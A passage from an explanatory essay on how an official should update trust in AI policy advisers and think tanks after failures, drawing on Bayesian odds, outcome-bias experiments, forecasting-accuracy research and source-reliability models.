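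McGann compiled the ranking by consulting people in several rounds, which for one edition included more than 8,100 think tanks and about 12,800 journalists, donors and policymakers. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, he gave participants 28 criteria, including research quality and independence. But no participant can have read the work of more than a small fraction of 8,100 organisations, so most participants must have relied on name recognition.

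Ranking think tanks by votes favours large, familiar institutions even when everyone answers honestly. Suppose 1,000 participants know think tank A and 30% of them admire it, while 100 know think tank B and 60% admire it. A gets 300 votes and B gets 60, although participants who know B are twice as likely to admire it as those who know A are to admire A.

Participants would have found independence especially hard to judge. After the New York Times investigated think tanks with foreign donors, McGann called the investigation a "witch hunt" that had produced no evidence of compromised work. He also dismissed complaints about undisclosed donors as too simplistic. McGann was right that a donation doesn't prove bias, but participants can hardly rate a think tank's independence without knowing who funds it.

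In *Who Will Index the Indexers?* (2009), the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, responded to the first ranking of think tanks by remarking that they exist to influence through ideas. A survey of journalists, donors and policymakers is a reasonable way to find out which ones have influence, but a much worse way to find out whose ideas were right. Tetlock's results for the experts journalists favoured suggest that fame may even be a slight warning sign.

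People have nonetheless used the index as evidence about AI advice. In one online discussion, a commenter noted that the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, both concerned with threats to humanity's survival, had ranked above Chatham House on AI, and took this as a sign that politicians trusted them. Another was wary because several little-known institutes had also ranked high. McGann died in 2021 and the programme ended the same year, so the index doesn't cover newer groups such as the AI Futures Project.

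## When should a poor record lower confidence in the next piece of advice?

Suppose an official checks an adviser's record instead of relying on reputation, and finds a recommendation that failed. When the same adviser sends her another report, she should usually trust it less than she would have before, but not ignore it. She can use probability to estimate roughly how much less.

### What one failure is worth

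Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds that the adviser is good, after the failure = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the failure if the adviser is good, divided by its probability if the adviser is poor. Suppose good advisers' recommendations succeed 70% of the time and poor advisers' 40%, and the official considers the two kinds equally likely, so the odds that the adviser is good start at 1 to 1. A good adviser fails 30% of the time and a poor one 60%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. The failure lowers the odds to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance that the adviser is good.

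The failure should lower the official's confidence in the next piece of advice by less than it lowers her confidence in the adviser, because even poor advisers are often right. Before the failure, she could expect the next recommendation to succeed with a probability of (0.5 × 70%) + (0.5 × 40%) = 55%. Afterwards, the probability is (0.33 × 70%) + (0.67 × 40%) = 50%, only five points lower.

The effect depends on how often good advisers fail. A funder that practises hits-based giving expects most of its grants to fail, so one failure reveals almost nothing about its judgement. Good advisers hardly ever get it wrong when they explain what a draft law requires, so one mistake there is serious. The table gives invented success rates for all three kinds of work, because nobody has measured the real ones:

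| | Policy advice | Hits-based grants | Explaining a draft law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good adviser succeeds | 70% | 35% | 95% |
| A poor adviser succeeds | 40% | 25% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.125 |
| Chance that the adviser is good, after one failure | 33% | 46% | 11% |
| Expected success next time, before any failure | 55% | 30% | 77.5% |
| Expected success after one failure | 50% | 29.6% | 63.9% |
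| Expected success after five failures in a row | 40.9% | 28.3% | 60% |

Five failed grants in a row lower the chance that a funder is good as much as one failure lowers the chance that the policy adviser is good. Counting failures is a poor way to judge such a funder anyway, because its value depends on the size of its few successes. The table also leaves out any harm that a failed grant does.

### When the record itself misleads

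These calculations assume that the official sees every result and that the results are independent. Real records seldom meet either assumption, and they are usually short.

Luck can produce a good short record. Someone who guesses at ten even-odds questions gets at least seven right 17% of the time (176 of the 1,024 possible sequences). An adviser who is right 70% of the time scores that well 65% of the time, so a score of seven or more multiplies the odds that an adviser is skilled rather than guessing by nearly four. But if ten advisers are all guessing, there is an 85% chance that at least one of them scores seven or more, and that adviser has good reason to publicise the score. A commenter on *The General Factor Of Correctness*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a swindler who tells half of 1,000 people that a share price will rise and the other half that it will fall,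 then repeats this with only those who heard the correct prediction. After eight rounds, about four people have heard only correct predictions. Hundreds of people write about the future of AI, so a few will have similar records by luck.

Results can also have a common cause. An adviser who assumes that AI progress is about to slow may get ten recommendations wrong for that one reason. If the average correlation between results is ρ, a record of n results is worth about this many independent ones:

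n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten decisions with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)), and a hundred provide just under two independent decisions' worth. This reduces the evidence from successes as well as failures. Ten failures that follow from one mistaken assumption are much weaker evidence of general incompetence than ten unrelated ones.

Finally, advisers often choose which results to report. If an adviser has been right about 30 of 60 recommendations but reports all the successes and only ten of the failures, readers see 30 successes out of 40, or 75% instead of 50%. An official can't correct for this unless she knows how many results are missing. Open Philanthropy's review of its grant forecasts is useful here because it gave how many forecasts staff had not yet scored.

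### Judging a decision by its result

People find it hard to treat a failure as weak evidence. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (wrong and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly right). In one case, a physician chose to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would raise his life expectancy by five years, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the man survived and −0.05 when they read that he died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions. Seven of the eight students who were asked whether outcomes should count said no, but they showed this outcome bias too.

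Another of their experiments is closer to the official's situation. In it, 111 students imagined that another student was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win each of them $20. Half the cards in the ordinary deck were red, but nobody knew the mix in the "mystery" deck. After two draws, the students said how willing they were to let the same person choose again.

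In one version, the other student drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. When both draws won, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let that person choose again and one became less willing. When both lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. But the loser had made the better choices, because a winning red card suggests that the mystery deck has many red cards and is a reason to stay with it, while a losing black card is a reason to switch.

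*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation experiment with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. They rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success, a large difference. The difference was still 0.64 standard deviations among people who said outcomes shouldn't count, so an official who knows about the bias will probably still have it.

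Baron and Hershey still think it is reasonable to use results when the person judging doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, or when a series of similar decisions reveals something about the probabilities. Lipshitz (1995) reports in *Judgment by Outcomes* that they later criticised other studies for failing to show that judging by outcomes was a bias. The students in Baron and Hershey's own experiments knew everything the physician knew. An official seldom knows that much about a think tank, so she has to rely partly on results. But if a think tank publishes its data, probabilities and reasoning, she can judge the reasoning directly, and one bad result should lower her confidence less than it would if the think tank published only conclusions. She could ask a colleague who doesn't know how things turned out to read the original report.

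Even a careful reader won't learn much about an organisation's judgement from a single report. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares the quality of forecasters' written reasoning with their accuracy in two sets of tournament data. For single forecasts, the correlation between a composite quality score and accuracy was only 0.16 in one set and 0.23 in the other. Human readers' ratings correlated less strongly with accuracy than the composite score in one set and slightly more strongly in the other. Across all of a forecaster's explanations, the composite score's correlation with accuracy rose to 0.46 and 0.51.

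### When the adviser deserves the blame

A failure is strong evidence against an adviser only if a poor adviser would have been far more likely than a good one to produce it. This is hard to establish when the advice was vague, because the official is partly judging her own interpretation of it. Suppose she mistakes 30% of successes for failures and 30% of failures for successes. A good adviser's recommendation then looks like a failure 42% of the time and a poor adviser's 54% of the time. An apparent failure lowers the chance that the adviser is good from 50% to 44%, whereas it would fall to 33% if she made no such mistakes. But if she is lenient about vague advice, advisers will learn to be vague, so she should lower her rating of them for vagueness before the results arrive. Khan could lose a lot of credibility over his forecast that China would have no commercial EUV machines for at least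 a decade, while Rasser and Wolf could lose hardly any over their prediction that the chip controls would "largely" succeed, because that is so hard to prove wrong.

She also needs to know whether anyone followed the advice. When a government changes a plan before carrying it out, even a good plan can end badly, so the likelihood ratio moves towards 1. It still seems fair to hold advisers responsible for delays and compromises they should have expected, but not for a government's reversal of their central idea. The mixed results of the chip controls are therefore weak evidence against Khan's plan, which Washington never fully tried.

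A failure should count for more if the adviser could have foreseen it, because good advisers are better than poor ones only at noticing dangers that are visible. But almost everything looks foreseeable afterwards. In a 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, people who knew how a story ended overestimated how likely that ending would have seemed to others beforehand. The official can look for warnings written down at the time, and then check how many other warnings by the same people came to nothing. In the case of the OpenAI grant, critics at the time raised the danger of speeding up AI, so Open Philanthropy's silence about it should count against the funder, but the outcome of the fight over Altman's job should not.

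Errors that all go the same way are more worrying than scattered ones. If an adviser is equally likely to guess too high or too low, five independent errors will fall on the same side only about 6% of the time, so such a run suggests a bias that will also affect the next report. Yet a steady bias is the easiest kind of error to correct. For example, superforecasters' low probabilities for AI progress in the existential risk tournament are a good reason to expect faster progress than they predict, but only weak evidence against their judgement in general.

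### Is it still the same adviser?

Even a failure that was clearly the adviser's fault should lower confidence in new advice only if its cause remains. A think tank's name on a report doesn't show who wrote it or how. If the official thinks there is an even chance that the new report comes from people she knows nothing about, the chance that its authors are good is about 42%, halfway between 33% and 50%. She shouldn't restore all the lost trust, because organisations tend to hire people who think like their existing staff, and because a think tank could otherwise clear its record by changing authors. But she can learn very little about Allen from Reinsch's forecast of large losses for American toolmakers, although CSIS published work by both.

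An adviser who has found and fixed the cause of a mistake should also lose less of the official's confidence. But anyone can claim to have learned lessons, and a new method has no record yet, so she needs evidence from later forecasts that the correction works. GiveWell's public forecasts on Metaculus could provide that evidence, whereas outsiders can't tell what, if anything, Open Philanthropy corrected after the OpenAI grant.

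### From one subject to another

The official also has to decide how closely the new question resembles the one the adviser got wrong. Forecasting skill carries over only partly even when the subject stays the same. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) studied 326 volunteers who forecast world events in a tournament with 188 questions. Accuracy on the first 94 questions to close correlated at 0.36 to 0.40 with accuracy on the other 94, depending on the scoring method. Someone who was one standard deviation better than average in the first half would therefore be, on average, only about 0.4 standard deviations better in the second. Few AI think tanks have even 94 scored forecasts.

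Once just 20 questions had been resolved, past performance predicted later accuracy better than intelligence, education and the other personal traits the researchers had measured. Until about 40 had been resolved, the most predictive part of that performance was how many forecasts people had made, which partly reflects how often they revised them. An official who has only a short record could check whether an adviser changes its forecasts in response to new information.

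Performance is less closely linked across different kinds of task. In *How generalizable is good judgment?* (2017), Mellers, Baker and colleagues gave superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates a series of reasoning tests. One test was to work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, which 40% of superforecasters got right, compared with 18% of ordinary forecasters and 11% of undergraduates. The superforecasters came first or tied for first on all the tests. But across all participants, scores on different kinds of test had an average correlation of only 0.20. None of the tests involved choosing a policy.

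Accuracy also falls as forecasts extend further into the future. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) notes that this happened to both specialists and generalists in Tetlock's long study of political experts, at a rate that varied with the region, the period and what they were predicting. A good record on next year's AI bills is therefore a weak reason to trust a forecast for 2040. In the tournament, forecasters' short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about the risks up to 2100.

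Understanding how something works and knowing whether it will happen may also be separate skills. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested AI models on both. In some fields, the models were fairly good at forecasting how an advance would work and when it would come. In every field, they did about as well as chance at judging whether an advance would happen at all, with accuracy from 46.4% to 51.6%. Human experts may be different, but the result is a reason to be careful about trusting an adviser's predictions of what Congress will do because the adviser explains AI well.

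*The General Factor Of Correctness* asks whether some people are good at being right across subjects. If so, an outsider could choose between economists by checking which of them had accepted an unpopular theory about the first settlement of the Americas before archaeologists confirmed it. The essay suggests scoring people only where they disagreed with most experts, because anybody can be right most of the time by repeating the consensus. On this test, advisers deserve credit if they expected rapid AI progress when most researchers did not, though less if they took the view from one another.

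This suggests that a failure on one subject should count against advice on another, but for less than it would on the same subject. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an adviser's quality on AI politics is the same as on AI technology, and that otherwise the two are unrelated. A failure on technology then lowers the chance that the adviser is good on politics from 50% to (0.4 × 33%) + (0.6 × 50%) = 43%, and the expected success of the next political advice from 55% to 53%. A loyal official could excuse any failure by defining the subject narrowly enough, so she should decide which questions belong together before she knows the results. By any reasonable grouping, a plan to influence another AI company by joining its board belongs with the OpenAI grant, and a grant for malaria nets doesn't.

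### Judging the claim and the adviser together

So far we have assumed that the official knows the earlier advice failed. More often she doesn't know, and has to judge a new claim and the adviser making it at the same time. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) found that people in experiments revise their opinions of both.

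The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of how to do this. In it, a reliable source always tells the truth, while an unreliable one answers at random, here by tossing a fair coin. Let h be the chance the official gave the claim beforehand and r the chance she gave that the adviser is reliable. After the adviser endorses the claim:

chance that the adviser is reliable = hr ÷ (hr + (1 − r)/2)

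chance that the claim is true = h(1 + r)/2 ÷ (hr + (1 − r)/2)

Suppose someone thinks an adviser is 50% likely to be reliable, and the adviser makes a claim she had considered only 10% likely. The chance that the claim is true rises to 25%, but the chance that the adviser is reliable drops to 17%. If a second adviser of the same standing independently makes the same claim, the claim's probability rises to 50%, and her trust in the first adviser recovers to 33%. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their trust when sources are independent or share a background, and their results support the model.

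In the model, an official can come to distrust an adviser for being right too early. In 2020, many officials would have thought it very unlikely that AI would soon write most of the leading companies' code, so by this logic they would have lost trust in anyone who predicted it. Distrust is a reasonable response to surprising claims in general, since most of them are false, but it means the official judges the adviser by the same beliefs she wanted the adviser to correct.

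Ulrike Hahn and colleagues simulated this kind of updating. Each agent started out about two-thirds confident in a source and heard ten reports from it. Agents that adjusted their trust according to how well the reports fitted their current beliefs ended up hardly more accurate than agents that never adjusted it. When a source was usually wrong, agents that had begun by trusting it failed to notice. Agents learned more about a source's reliability if they knew how often such claims were true, but their final beliefs became only somewhat more accurate, and only in some conditions. An adviser's agreement with what the official already thinks is therefore a poor substitute for a record of results.

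Differences in initial trust can also drive people apart, as Henderson and Gebharter explore in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*. For example, a safety group claims that a proposed rule will help, and an industry group claims that it won't. Two officials are each 50% confident that the rule will help. The first gives the safety group an 80% chance of being reliable and the industry group 20%, and the second does the reverse. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, hearing both claims leaves the first official 86% confident that the rule will help and the second 14%. The first official's trust in the industry group also falls from 20% to about 5%. Each official could then sincerely describe the group the other trusts more as discredited, although nobody has yet scored either group's predictions.

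### Distrust is not reversal

An official who stops trusting an adviser shouldn't start believing the opposite of whatever the adviser recommends. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a report from a source with no reliability doesn't change her confidence. If she thought a chip ban had a 60% chance of working, a worthless report in favour of it leaves her estimate at 60% rather than lowering it to 40%.

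Reversing the advice makes sense only if the question has just two answers and there is strong evidence that the adviser is wrong more often than chance. Getting three or fewer of ten even-odds questions right is not strong evidence, because a guesser does that badly 17% of the time.

Policy questions usually have more than two answers. Suppose there are five possible policies, and an adviser picks the best one only 10% of the time, which is worse than the 20% expected from choosing at random. Each of the other four then has, on average, a 22.5% chance of being the best, so knowing which policy to avoid barely helps. For the same reason, the poor adviser's 40% success rate isn't evidence for doing the reverse of what they recommend, because the reverse might succeed even less often. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause doesn't show that governments should impose a pause, or that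 asking companies for commitments is useless.

### Is a better adviser available?

How the official should respond to a poor record depends on who else she could ask. In the first example, one failure lowered the next advice's chance of success to 50%. If half of the advisers with no record are good, a newcomer's advice has a 55% chance of success, and she should switch. If only 30% of them are good, the newcomer's chance is 49%, and the adviser who failed is still very slightly better. If she would succeed only 45% of the time on her own, taking advice from either is better than deciding alone. Switching also has a disadvantage that these figures don't include, because she may know how to correct for the old adviser's biases but won't know the newcomer's.

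Generalist forecasters may not be much better than the specialists they would replace. Mellers and colleagues repeat the well-known figure that superforecasters beat American intelligence analysts by about 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls this a common misconception, because the result came from the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts. In the best study that review found, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. *Can policymakers trust forecasters?*, a review from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, likewise concludes that the top forecasters seem only slightly better than specialists, and that few studies have compared them. An official may therefore gain more by combining several advisers' probabilities, as the tournament's medians suggest, than by replacing one kind of adviser with another.

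How much better an adviser could do depends on the subject. According to *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, professional forecasters on the Metaculus website, answering mostly geopolitical questions, beat someone who always says 50% by 0.13 on the Brier score. In sports, even prediction markets beat that baseline by only 0.04. Open Philanthropy's staff beat it by 0.033 when forecasting their own grants. If grants are as hard to predict as sports, hardly anyone could have done much better, but if they are more like geopolitics, the staff could have improved a good deal. We could find out which is true only by comparing the staff's forecasts with someone else's on the same grants.

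Forecasters also can't replace everything a think tank does. They can estimate how many companies will leave California if a bill passes, but somebody still has to write the bill. If the official distrusts a think tank's predictions but likes its legal drafting, she can keep using it for drafting and get her forecasts elsewhere.

AI models are another possible source. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still outperformed individual AI systems on a current leaderboard. It describes studies that found AI equal to superforecasters as unreliable, because they used questions whose answers were already known and can leak into what the AI sees. However, its detailed quarterly comparisons end in mid-2025, and models have improved greatly since.

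AI forecasters, like human advisers, are more accurate on some subjects than others. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), average scores ranged from 49.1 on culture to 63.2 on health, where higher is better, when the models could search both a news archive and the web. Searching usually helped, but it made every model less accurate in at least one subject, and some of the largest losses were in geopolitics. An official who wants to know whether a model would advise her better on AI policy than her think tanks do could ask them all the same questions on the same day, before anyone knows the answers.
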